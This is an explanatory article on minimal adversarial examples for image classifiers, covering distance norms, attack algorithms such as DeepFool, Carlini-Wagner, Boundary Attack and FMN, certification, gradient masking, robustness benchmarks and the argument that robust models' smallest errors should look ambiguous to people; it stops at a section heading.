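# Minimal adversarial examples that people also find hard to classify

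## What are adversarial examples, and what makes one minimal?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a model correctly labels a picture as a school bus, but after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small to see, the model labels it an ostrich. Many different changes to the same picture will make the model misclassify it. The smallest such change produces the minimal adversarial example, which is the picture nearest to the original that the model classifies differently.

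For most image models, the smallest change that causes a misclassification looks to people like faint noise or is invisible. Some researchers have therefore proposed that a robust model's minimal adversarial examples should be pictures that people also find ambiguous, such as a handwritten figure halfway between a 4 and a 9.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces attacks of this general kind back to 1988, and adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which showed that deep image networks have the same weakness. Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method of attack in the same year. Szegedy and colleagues were already looking for minimal examples, in the sense of the smallest change that would give a picture a wrong label of their choosing.

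### Pictures, classifiers and distances

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale picture of h by w pixels as a list of h × w brightness values between 0 and 1. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 32 by 32 pixel colour picture has 3,072 values and is a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation, written δ, is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to the picture value by value.

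Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, so the smallest change a file can hold is 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that a classifier has no good reason to react to anything smaller. Real networks can react to changes of 1/255. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a photograph-recognition network, misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

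The classifier is a function f that takes the list and returns a label. A neural network computes a score for every class, converts the scores into probabilities, and returns the most probable class. f therefore divides the space of pictures into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is where the regions meet and the two most probable classes are tied.

To speak of the "nearest" picture on the other side of the boundary, one needs a measure of distance. Three are standard, and all of them are norms, meaning rules that turn a perturbation into a single size. Take a greyscale picture of four pixels and the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0):

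- The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, here 0.4.

A change can be small under one of these norms and large under another. Suppose an attacker adds 0.01 to all 3,072 values of a small colour picture. The L∞ size is only 0.01, less than three of the 255 brightness steps, while the L2 size is about 0.55 and the L0 size is 1,024, which is every pixel. If the attacker instead adds 0.55 to the red value of a single pixel, the L2 size is nearly the same, but the L0 size is 1 and the L∞ size is 0.55, and the result is a coloured dot. A minimal adversarial example is therefore always minimal under a particular norm, and a different norm will generally give a different example. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure perfectly matches human judgements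 of similarity. They use these three because earlier work did.

### Two ways to pose the question

The minimal problem asks for the smallest change that alters the answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

Every value of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) posed the problem in this form, with the L2 norm, in *DeepFool*. Szegedy and colleagues had used a targeted version, which replaces the condition with f(x + δ) = l for a chosen label l. Solving the targeted problem for every wrong label and keeping the solution nearest to x gives the answer to the untargeted problem, which is the smallest change that leads the model to any wrong label.

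The budgeted problem is to determine whether any perturbation δ within a fixed budget ε, meaning ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, changes the answer. This is the natural problem in security, where a defender wants a guarantee against every attack of a stated kind. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases its account of robustness on this problem.

Solving the minimal problem for a picture also answers the budgeted question at every ε, because an attack exists exactly when ε is at least the minimal distance. One answer to the budgeted question shows only whether an attack exists at that ε, so narrowing down the minimal distance takes many answers at different budgets.

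In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker looks for the perturbation within a size limit that most increases the model's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer). Such an attack tends to use the whole limit and produce a picture well inside the region the model gets wrong. A minimal adversarial example lies at the boundary, where the model's answer changes, so it is the one to show people when testing whether they hesitate there.

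### A case small enough to work by hand

A simple classifier takes two inputs, z₁ and z₂, and outputs "yes" when the score 3z₁ + 4z₂ − 5 is positive and "no" when it is negative. Its weights are w = (3, 4) and its offset is b = −5. The inputs are plain numbers, so the limits of 0 and 1 do not apply. For the input x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, a clear "yes".

The decision boundary is the line 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 5. The score falls fastest when x moves directly against w, and in that direction it falls by the length of w, √(3² + 4²) = 5, for every unit travelled. A score of 20 therefore runs out after 20/5 = 4 units, and no other direction gets there sooner. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general formula for a linear classifier: the smallest perturbation is minus the score, times w, divided by the squared length of w. Here that is

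δ = −(20/25) × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2)

which carries x to (0.6, 0.8). The score there is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. Strictly speaking that is a tie, and it takes a hair more to tip the answer over, so *DeepFool* multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02.

The nearest point is different under the other norms. For L∞, both inputs decrease by the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights (3 + 4 = 7), which is 20/7, or about 2.86. The resulting point is near (0.14, 1.14). For L0, changing one input is enough, since lowering the second from 4 to −1 also brings the score to zero.

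In the budgeted problem, the same classifier has no adversarial example within an L2 budget of 3, but it has one within 4.5. An attacker who uses the full 4.5 to lower the score as much as possible reaches (0.3, 0.4), where the score is −2.5. This point is past the boundary, so it is not the closest adversarial example.

A deep network has no such formula because its boundary bends, so people have to rely on search algorithms, which may miss the nearest point. Any adversarial example that a search finds still sets an upper limit on the distance to that point.

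### What counts as a mistake

The definition of an adversarial example does not require the change to be invisible to people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) insist on this point in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Otherwise nobody could make an adversarial example for a human, because a change that altered someone's answer would by definition be one they perceived. They also reject defining a mistake as a departure from whatever a person would answer. However, the true class of a perturbed photograph is hard to determine when the picture no longer shows a real scene. They therefore use a common working rule, which takes the human label of the original picture as correct and assumes that the perturbation is too small to change it. That assumption is reasonable for tiny changes but much less so for large ones.

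### Three image sets

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of labelled pictures. MNIST holds handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in greyscale, at 28 by 28 pixels. Nearly every pixel is close to 1 (ink) or 0 (blank paper), so a digit stays readable even after large changes to its pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues changed MNIST pixels by 0.25 and noted that people read the results without difficulty. The usual L∞ budget is 0.3. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that with a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, and then no classifier can be right.

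CIFAR-10 consists of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, dogs, airplanes and trucks. The usual perturbation budgets are much tighter than on MNIST, at 8/255 under L∞ or 0.5 under L2. The dataset remains a standard benchmark. For example, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses its full test set of 10,000 images.

ImageNet is closer to ordinary photography. It has 1,000 classes, and networks commonly take its pictures as input at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. The usual L∞ budget is 4/255. Some classes are so specific ("Chesapeake Bay retriever") that Elsayed and colleagues doubted typical people could identify them, and they merged some of the classes into six familiar groups for their experiment. This matters for any comparison with human judgement, because a person may hesitate over an unambiguous picture if they don't know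 dog breeds.

### Summing up a whole model

Each test picture has its own minimal distance, but researchers want one figure for the model. *DeepFool* divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the picture's L2 length and took the average. The result was 0.2 for LeNet, a small network, on MNIST and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a large one, on ImageNet.

Two other summaries are more common now. The median adversarial distance is the perturbation size at which the model misclassifies half the test pictures. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within a budget ε. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) reported both in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. For the median, they assigned a distance of zero to pictures the model already got wrong and infinity to pictures on which every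 attack failed. The median doesn't require choosing ε, but robust accuracy does, because it counts the pictures whose adversarial distance is greater than ε.

Their results for three MNIST models show how much can depend on where it goes. The table compares an undefended network, Mądry and colleagues' network, and Binary ABS, Schott and colleagues' model, which first rounds every pixel to black or white.

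| Model | L∞ median | Accuracy at L∞ 0.3 | L2 median | Accuracy at L2 1.5 | L0 median | Accuracy at L0 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended network | 0.08 | 0% | 1.1 | 8% | 9 | 19% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 0.34 | 88% | 1.4 | 35% | 4 | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 | 77% | 1.3 | 39% | 36 | 82% |

At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the network of Mądry and colleagues is more accurate than Binary ABS, 88% to 77%. But its median adversarial distance is 0.34, which means its accuracy falls to 50% when the budget grows by only 0.04. At a budget of 0.35, Binary ABS is well ahead. Mądry and colleagues trained their network for a budget of 0.3, and Schott and colleagues call its lead there an artefact of the threshold.

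A defender who really does face attacks of at most 0.3 should still prefer the network that is more accurate at 0.3. The median also involves a choice, because it fixes the share of failures at one half. It would not reveal that a model failed on 40% of pictures after an invisible change. A plot of accuracy against perturbation size avoids having to choose either a size or a share of failures.

The table also shows that a network's robustness can depend on the norm used to measure changes. The network that withstands large L∞ changes fails on half its pictures after a change to four pixels, fewer than it takes to make the undefended network fail as often.

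Both summaries overstate a model's robustness if the attacks are weak. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define true robust accuracy as the share of pictures for which no successful perturbation exists within the budget. They note that any measured value is an upper bound, because someone may later find a stronger attack.

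### Adversarial training

The main way to raise these numbers is adversarial training, which means attacking a model during training and teaching it the correct labels for the resulting examples. Szegedy and colleagues tried it in 2013, but finding each example took a lot of computation. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with an attack that takes a single step. On MNIST, their network's error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

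Single-step attacks turned out to be a poor teacher at larger budgets, because networks learned to resist the one step and little else. Mądry and colleagues put several steps in its place and wrote the aim as a contest:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct label and L is the loss. For each batch of pictures, the procedure first searches within the budget ε for the perturbations that raise the loss most (the inner maximum), then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures (the outer minimum). The objective doesn't cover pictures more than ε away from the originals, which fits the sudden drop just past 0.3 in the MNIST results.

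In 2017, adversarial training gave Mądry and colleagues 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their hardest direct attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and found that the most robust CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28% under the same limit. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the average loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures is larger, at nearly 18 points.

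## How is the smallest perturbation found, and how far can the result be trusted?

No formula gives the smallest perturbation for a deep network, so attacks start from some picture and improve it step by step. Most use the gradient, which lists how fast a score changes as each pixel value changes. A forward pass through the network gives the scores, and a backward pass gives the gradient. Researchers call these passes queries and count them to compare how much computation attacks need.

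A toy classifier with a curved boundary shows what can go wrong. It takes two numbers and outputs "yes" when their product is greater than 1, so its score is f(z) = z₁z₂ − 1 and its boundary is the curve z₁z₂ = 1. At the input x = (3, 3) the score is 8. The nearest boundary points are about (2.62, 0.38) and its mirror image (0.38, 2.62), both at an L2 distance of √7, or about 2.65.

### DeepFool: repeated linear approximation

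DeepFool pretends that the classifier is linear near the current point, applies the linear formula, moves to the point it gives, and repeats until the label changes. For two classes, each step is

r = −f(x′) × ∇f(x′) / ‖∇f(x′)‖²

as Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) set out in *Deep Defense*. Here x′ is the current point and ∇f(x′) is the gradient there. The final perturbation is the sum of the steps. With more classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class and steps towards the closest.

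In the toy example the gradient at (3, 3) is also (3, 3), so the first step is −8 × (3, 3)/18 = (−1.33, −1.33). It leads to (1.67, 1.67), where the score is 1.78. The next two steps lead to (1.13, 1.13) and (1.01, 1.01), and the search converges to (1, 1). That point is on the boundary, but its distance from x is √8, or about 2.83, which is 7% more than the minimum. DeepFool doesn't search along the boundary for a nearer point.

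### Carlini and Wagner: a penalty

Carlini and Wagner replaced the requirement that the model be wrong with a penalty for its being right. With the confidence margin set to zero, as the search for a minimal example requires, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ + c × max(L(x + δ), 0)

where L is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. L is positive while the model is right. Once the model is wrong the penalty disappears, and only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce.

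The constant c sets how heavily the search weighs a lower score against a smaller perturbation. The linear classifier from the previous section has a score of 20 that falls by 5 for every unit travelled, so each unit adds 1 to the size and takes 5c off the penalty. If c is below 0.2, the best solution is not to move, and the attack fails. If c is above 0.2, the best solution is to move all the way to the boundary.

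In a deep network the right c differs from picture to picture, so the attack repeats the whole search several times, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) ran nine searches of up to 250 steps for each picture in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*.

### Boundary Attack: a walk that needs only labels

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a method that uses neither gradients nor scores, only the model's final answer. It works from the far side of the boundary:

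1. Draw random noise until the model gives it a label other than the original picture's.
2. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original picture the same.
3. If the model is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new picture if the model is still wrong. Otherwise go back and draw another step.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curvature there, and the attack shortens them. The inward steps shrink as the picture nears the closest point to the original that it can reach, and the search ends when they are close to zero.

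In the toy example, DeepFool stops at (1, 1), but a step along the curve in either direction brings the point closer to (3, 3). A boundary walk would therefore move from (1, 1) to one of the two points on the curve nearest to (3, 3).

On undefended networks, Boundary Attack's walk found changes about as small as those found by attacks with full access to the model. Brendel and colleagues measured a median squared change per pixel value on CIFAR-10 of 5.6 millionths for Boundary Attack, 5.8 for DeepFool and 7.5 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Carlini–Wagner found the smallest changes on MNIST, and DeepFool found the smallest on all three ImageNet networks.

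The drawback is that the walk may need hundreds of thousands of updates, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Boundary Attack++ estimates the gradient's direction from the model's labels and needs far fewer queries, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021). Where gradients are available, the attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) uses them to find which way the boundary runs, and follows it towards the original picture.

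### FMN: a budget that adapts

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues alternates between changing a budget ε and looking for the best perturbation within it. It uses the same L as above, and g is the gradient of L. The budget changes in one of three ways:

- If the search has not yet found a misclassified picture, ε = ‖δ‖ + L/‖g‖. This is the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary.
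- If it has found one but the current picture is classified correctly, ε grows slightly, to ε(1 + γ).
- If the current picture is misclassified, ε shrinks to ε(1 − γ), or to the smallest size found so far if that is smaller.

The perturbation then takes a step that lowers L:

δ ← δ − α × g/‖g‖₂

The attack cuts δ back to size ε, clips the pixel values to the allowed range, and repeats. Both γ and α shrink during the run, so the picture crosses back and forth over the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts. FMN returns the misclassified picture with the smallest δ found during the run.

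The first rule uses the ordinary length of g when the perturbation is measured in L2, and the sum of the absolute values of g's entries when it is measured in L∞. For the linear classifier in the previous section, the rule gives the exact answers at the first step, 20/5 = 4 for L2 and 20/7 ≈ 2.86 for L∞. On real networks, FMN rarely needed more than 100 steps.

### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimal distance, because a smaller perturbation may also work. Running more attacks and keeping the smallest successful perturbation for each picture can only lower the bound. If every attack fails, that proves nothing about the minimum.

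Certification is a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance of the input. That distance is a lower bound on the size of the smallest perturbation.

A simple certificate shows that the toy classifier has no adversarial example within 1.4 of the input (3, 3). The length of the score's gradient at any point equals the point's distance from (0, 0). The input is 4.24 from (0, 0), so the gradient's length is at most 5.64 anywhere within 1.4 of the input. Within that distance the score can fall by at most 1.4 × 5.64 = 7.9, and it would have to fall by 8 to reach the boundary. DeepFool's result gives an upper bound of 2.83. The true minimum is 2.65, but from the two bounds alone we would know only that it lies between 1.4 and 2.83.

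Calculating the smallest perturbation exactly usually takes too much computation for deep networks. Certification methods therefore compute a cruder but provable bound, as Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Another approach, randomised smoothing, classifies perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of a picture and combines the answers. Its guarantee holds with high probability but is not certain.

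The two bounds can be far apart. For their own MNIST model, Schott and colleagues calculated a mean certified L2 distance of 0.69, while the best attacks they could run gave a median of 2.3. That is more than three times as large, though the ratio is rough because it compares a median with a mean. For a typical picture, nobody knew whether a smaller adversarial example existed between these distances. The certified distance was still larger than the average guarantee of 0.48 that they cite from earlier work by Hein and Andriushchenko.

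### Gradient masking

The gap can also be wide because an attack has failed badly. Zhang and colleagues say a model masks its gradients when the local gradient doesn't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. The examples still exist, but a search that follows the gradient misses them.

As an extreme case, suppose the earlier linear classifier outputs only +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no" instead of its score. Every input keeps its label and the boundary doesn't move, so the nearest adversarial example is still 4 units away. But the output is now flat on both sides of the boundary, so the gradient is zero and DeepFool's formula divides by zero. Boundary Attack would find the example as easily as before, because it uses only the labels.

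Masking in real networks is usually less complete and often unintended. A network's probabilities can come so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Random processing inside a model can make the loss so jagged that each step of the search goes in a different direction.

Zhang and colleagues used two checks to test whether an attack's failures can be trusted. They plotted the loss on a small plane through the picture to see whether it was smooth enough for the attack to follow. They also replaced the network's final layer with one that guarantees an adversarial example close to every test picture, then ran the attack. If an attack misses these examples, it is too weak for its failures to count as evidence.

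### The Mądry network on MNIST

The best illustration is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They also measured its resistance to L2 changes, and reported a median adversarial distance above 5. Schott and colleagues tested the same network with a wider set of attacks:

| Attack | Median L2 distance | Accuracy at L2 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 9.0 | 91% |
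| Repeated gradient steps | 4.8 | 88% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.4 | 37% |

All three rows are for the same network. With the gradient attacks alone, it seemed to withstand L2 changes more than four times as large as the median of 1.1 for an undefended network. Boundary Attack removed nearly all of that advantage.

Pintor and colleagues later found still smaller perturbations. The median size was 4.22 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, 1.34 with the boundary walk that uses gradients, and 1.23 with FMN. On an undefended MNIST network, Carlini–Wagner reached 1.49 and FMN 1.41. Carlini–Wagner therefore came within 6% of the best result on the undefended network, but its median on the first network was more than three times the best.

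FMN also uses gradients, so the Mądry network's gradients must be useful in at least some places. Pintor and colleagues suggest that such networks have noisy gradients and flat regions around the original pictures, which hinder a search that starts there. Boundary walks start from a misclassified picture instead. FMN's figure of 1.23 came from several runs per picture, some of which also started from a misclassified picture. With one setting for all pictures, its median was 1.42.

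### Which attacks do researchers use now?

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 passes per picture. They scored each by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any attack in the benchmark had found, with 100% as a perfect match. For L2 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, DDN and APGD both averaged 92.9%, FMN 90.8% and DeepFool 40.6%. DDN is a forerunner of FMN that works only with L2. APGD is a budgeted attack that adjusts its own step size, and the benchmark ran it at different budgets to find the smallest that worked.

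The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives L2 scores for three of the five models, using the same implementation of each attack for all three. FAB is a boundary-following attack that, like DeepFool, relies on linear approximation.

| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Network that masks gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 0.9% |
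| Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 1.2% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| FMN | 97.6% | 96.4% | 83.7% |
| APGD | 96.8% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

On the masking network, DeepFool changed the label of every picture but still scored 0.9%, because its perturbations were far larger than they needed to be. Therefore, a 100% success rate does not show whether the examples are minimal.

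An attack's measured strength also depends on how it is programmed. One library's version of APGD scored about 26% on L1 attacks (which measure a perturbation by the sum of its absolute changes), while the original code scored 90.9%. The library's version began from five random starting points at each budget instead of one, so it used up its passes before trying smaller budgets. Bugs can also make an attack look too strong. One in an early version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. They now recommend saving the attacked pictures and measuring them with a separate program.

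By July 2026, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner were no longer the usual tools. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built the tests in *Adversarial Frontiers* from seven other minimum-norm attacks. Four are FMN, DDN, a minimum-norm version of APGD, and σ-zero, an L0 attack that had the top L0 score in AttackBench. The other three, ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD, use a penalty as Carlini–Wagner does, but adjust its weight c during the run, so they don't have to restart for each value.

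### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Most published robustness figures come from a budgeted test, AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks in a fixed order with no settings to tune, and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail. *NERO-Net* (2026), a study of robust network design, lists the four:

- APGD, aimed at any wrong label.
- APGD again, aimed at particular wrong labels and with a different loss, which depends on the ratio of differences between scores.
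- FAB, also aimed at particular labels.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and needs no gradients.

AutoAttack combines gradient attacks with Square Attack to guard against gradient masking, since a model that defeats the gradient attacks may still fail against Square Attack. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at fixed L∞ and L2 budgets. Before this shared test, each research group chose its own attacks, which made weak defences look strong.

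AutoAttack's result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one defence that relies on random processing had 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Zhang and colleagues cut that to 11% with an attack adapted to the defence.

Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own combination of attacks on 13 models that they had not used to design the combination. With up to 12,000 passes per picture, their combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 at the standard L2 budgets, and left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model, whose accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under their combination. Under L∞, AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower on average.

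The best current attacks largely agree for well-studied models and norms, which is some reason to trust them. But these attacks are similar to one another. All those in the 2026 combination follow gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the combination doesn't give a faithful result for models that mask their gradients. AutoAttack tests models within a fixed perturbation budget, so it doesn't return minimal distances.

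### What this means for ambiguous-looking examples

An attack can't establish that the perturbation it found is the smallest one that changes a model's answer. Suppose a researcher attacks a model that reads handwritten digits, and the smallest adversarial example found for a 4 looks halfway to a 9. This doesn't show that the model makes mistakes only where people would hesitate, because the search may have missed a fainter, meaningless pattern of dots that also changes the answer. On the Mądry network, repeated gradient steps produced L2 adversarial examples more than three times as far from the originals as those that Boundary Attack found.

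One small, meaningless perturbation is therefore enough to show that a model's minimal adversarial examples don't look ambiguous to people, and no later attack can reverse that. An ambiguous-looking example supports the opposite claim only to the extent that the search for smaller perturbations was thorough. For this reason, Schott and colleagues chose which pictures to show by running every applicable attack on each digit, including some that use no gradients and one designed against their own model, and keeping the smallest perturbation found. Even so, their certificate ruled out smaller adversarial examples only up to an average distance of 0.69.

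## Why should a good classifier's smallest errors look ambiguous to people?

By 2018, ordinary networks could classify about 99% of MNIST's test digits correctly, but Schott and colleagues argued that nobody had yet solved the dataset. They counted it as solved only if a model classified at least 99% of unaltered digits correctly and its adversarial examples were meaningful to people. They wrote that minimal adversarial examples become meaningful when they start to look like digits that could belong to either class. Such images lie near the perceptual boundary, where people's answers switch from one category to another.

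A good classifier needs both high accuracy and minimal adversarial examples that look ambiguous to people. The undefended network that Schott and colleagues tested was 99.1% accurate, but people can barely see the changes in its minimal L2 adversarial examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each picture the label of the most similar training picture. Its answer switches halfway between training pictures of different digits, so some of its minimal adversarial examples are blends of two digits, but it is only 96.9% accurate.

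### The argument and its premises

The argument for the standard starts from perfect agreement between a classifier and people:

1. The correct answer for any picture, altered or not, is the label that people give it.
2. A good classifier gives the correct answer for every picture that people can label.
3. The classifier and people therefore divide the space of pictures into the same regions, with the same boundaries.
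4. A minimal adversarial example lies on the classifier's boundary, so it lies on people's boundary too.
5. Pictures on people's boundary look ambiguous to them.

Agreeing with people on every picture they can label is a demanding requirement. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make it the goal of robust classification in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, and they include rare or strange inputs as well as typical data. Test accuracy is a much weaker requirement, because test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a panda photograph with a little noise added. The result is no longer a photograph, so it falls outside the data, but people still see a panda. A classifier can correctly label every picture the data could contain and still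 get this one wrong.

Some researchers also dispute that people's labels are the correct answers. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) argues that an adversarial example is a departure from correct behaviour, which human labels may only be the best available way to approximate. People fall for optical illusions, and he would ideally like a model that is harder to fool than a person. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone says.

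This objection is weak for handwritten digits, since whether a digit is a 4 depends almost entirely on whether readers take it for one. It matters more for ImageNet, where people may hesitate over an image only because they don't know the dog breed. A model that has learned the breed shouldn't be uncertain about that image.

If every premise holds, a classifier that agrees perfectly with people will have minimal adversarial examples that look ambiguous to them. So if people label one of a classifier's minimal adversarial examples without hesitation, the classifier is imperfect. But ambiguous-looking examples don't prove that a classifier is good, because a flawed one may produce them too.

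### Two distances to compare

Tramèr and colleagues write the human label as a function O. It takes any picture and returns either one of the classes or ⊥, a "garbage class" for pictures that people can't label, such as pure noise in a digit-reading task. For a picture x with human label y, the smallest label-changing perturbation has the size

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖Δ‖ for which O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥

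Suppose the model labels x correctly. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest picture that the model labels differently, and let ε*(x) be the distance to the nearest picture that people put in a different class. If d(x) is larger than ε*(x), the model is too invariant, because it keeps the old label on a picture at distance ε*(x) that people put in a new class. Such a picture is called an invariance adversarial example. If d(x) is smaller than ε*(x), the model switches before people do, and it is usually too sensitive. Even if the two distances are equal, the model and people may switch at different pictures.

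So a model whose minimal distance at x exceeds ε*(x) must be wrong about some picture. On MNIST, ε*(x) can be quite small. Goodfellow looked for the closest pair of digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. Under L2, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. If a model labels both correctly, its label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. At least one of the two digits therefore has a minimal distance of about 1.4 or less, however good the model is.

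### Three models in two dimensions

In this example, two numbers, z₁ and z₂, stand in for a picture. People answer "yes" when z₁ is positive and "no" when it is negative, and they ignore z₂. (Tramèr and colleagues use the same rule for the human label in a toy task with more dimensions.) From the starting point x = (2, 0), the nearest point at which people switch is (0, 0), so ε*(x) = 2 under L2.

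**An over-sensitive model** might answer "yes" when z₁ + 3z₂ is positive. Its score at x is then 2 and its weights have length √10 ≈ 3.16, so the nearest boundary point is (1.8, −0.6), at a distance of 2/3.16 = 0.63. People see no change there, because z₁ has hardly moved and most of the perturbation went into z₂, which means nothing to them.

This model would still make no errors on data in which z₂ is always 0, because its score there is z₁. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* uses a similar construction to show that a classifier can classify all its data correctly and still have an adversarial example for every data point.

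The matched model answers "yes" when z₁ + 0.1z₂ is positive. The nearest point on its boundary is 1.99 away from x, at about (0.02, −0.20), which is almost exactly where people switch answers.

The **over-invariant model** outputs "yes" when z₁ is greater than −1. The nearest point on its boundary is (−1, 0), at a distance of 3, but people switch to "no" at a distance of 2. The model therefore outputs "yes" for inputs with z₁ between −1 and 0, which people classify as "no".

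If we ranked the models by minimal distance alone, the over-invariant one would come first. It fails the ambiguity standard because people have already settled on "no" at (−1, 0). The standard can therefore catch models that change their answer too late as well as those that change it too early, which simply requiring larger distances can't do.

### People have no sharp boundary

The example so far assumes that people's answers switch abruptly at z₁ = 0, so nobody would hesitate at (0.02, −0.20), where the answer is still "yes". This simplification is common in the theory. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) introduced an "oracle" that supplies the correct labels and defined it as free of noise, even though for images the oracle is often a group of human annotators.

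People disagree with one another, and their answers change gradually as a picture changes. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) compared people and classifiers on pictures that shift step by step from one concept to another. The classifiers tended to switch labels more abruptly than people, and at different points in the series.

A more realistic version of the example replaces the sharp rule with the share of people who answer "yes", given by 1/(1 + e^(−2z₁)). This share is 98% at the starting point and 50% at z₁ = 0. The table gives the share at the point where each model's output switches. It includes a fourth model, the corner model, which outputs "yes" only when z₁ is above 0 and z₂ is above −1.99.

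| Model | Nearest switching point | Distance from (2, 0) | People answering "yes" there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-sensitive | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.63 | 97% |
| Matched | (0.02, −0.20) | 1.99 | 51% |
| Corner | (2, −1.99) | 1.99 | 98% |
| Over-invariant | (−1, 0) | 3 | 12% |

Because people's answers vary like this, the standard needs a threshold for how much they must disagree before a picture counts as ambiguous. Tramèr and colleagues had to choose a threshold to measure human labels. They showed digits to 40 people and accepted a new label when at least 70% agreed on it, so a picture that splits people evenly has no human label under their rule.

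People rarely disagree about unaltered MNIST digits. For 98 of 100 such digits, all the evaluators who saw the digit gave it the same label, and over 90% agreed on the other two. If people do disagree about a model's minimal adversarial examples, hard-to-read original digits are therefore unlikely to be the cause.

An even split can also arise either because everyone is unsure or because half are certain of one answer and half of the other. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) mentions "the dress", a photograph that became famous because some viewers saw a blue and black dress and others a white and gold one. Many of them were certain of what they saw. Schott and colleagues' wording, "could belong to either class", better fits a picture that leaves each viewer unsure than one that divides viewers into two confident groups. To distinguish these cases, an experiment has to ask people both what they see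 and how sure they are.

### The same distance in a different direction

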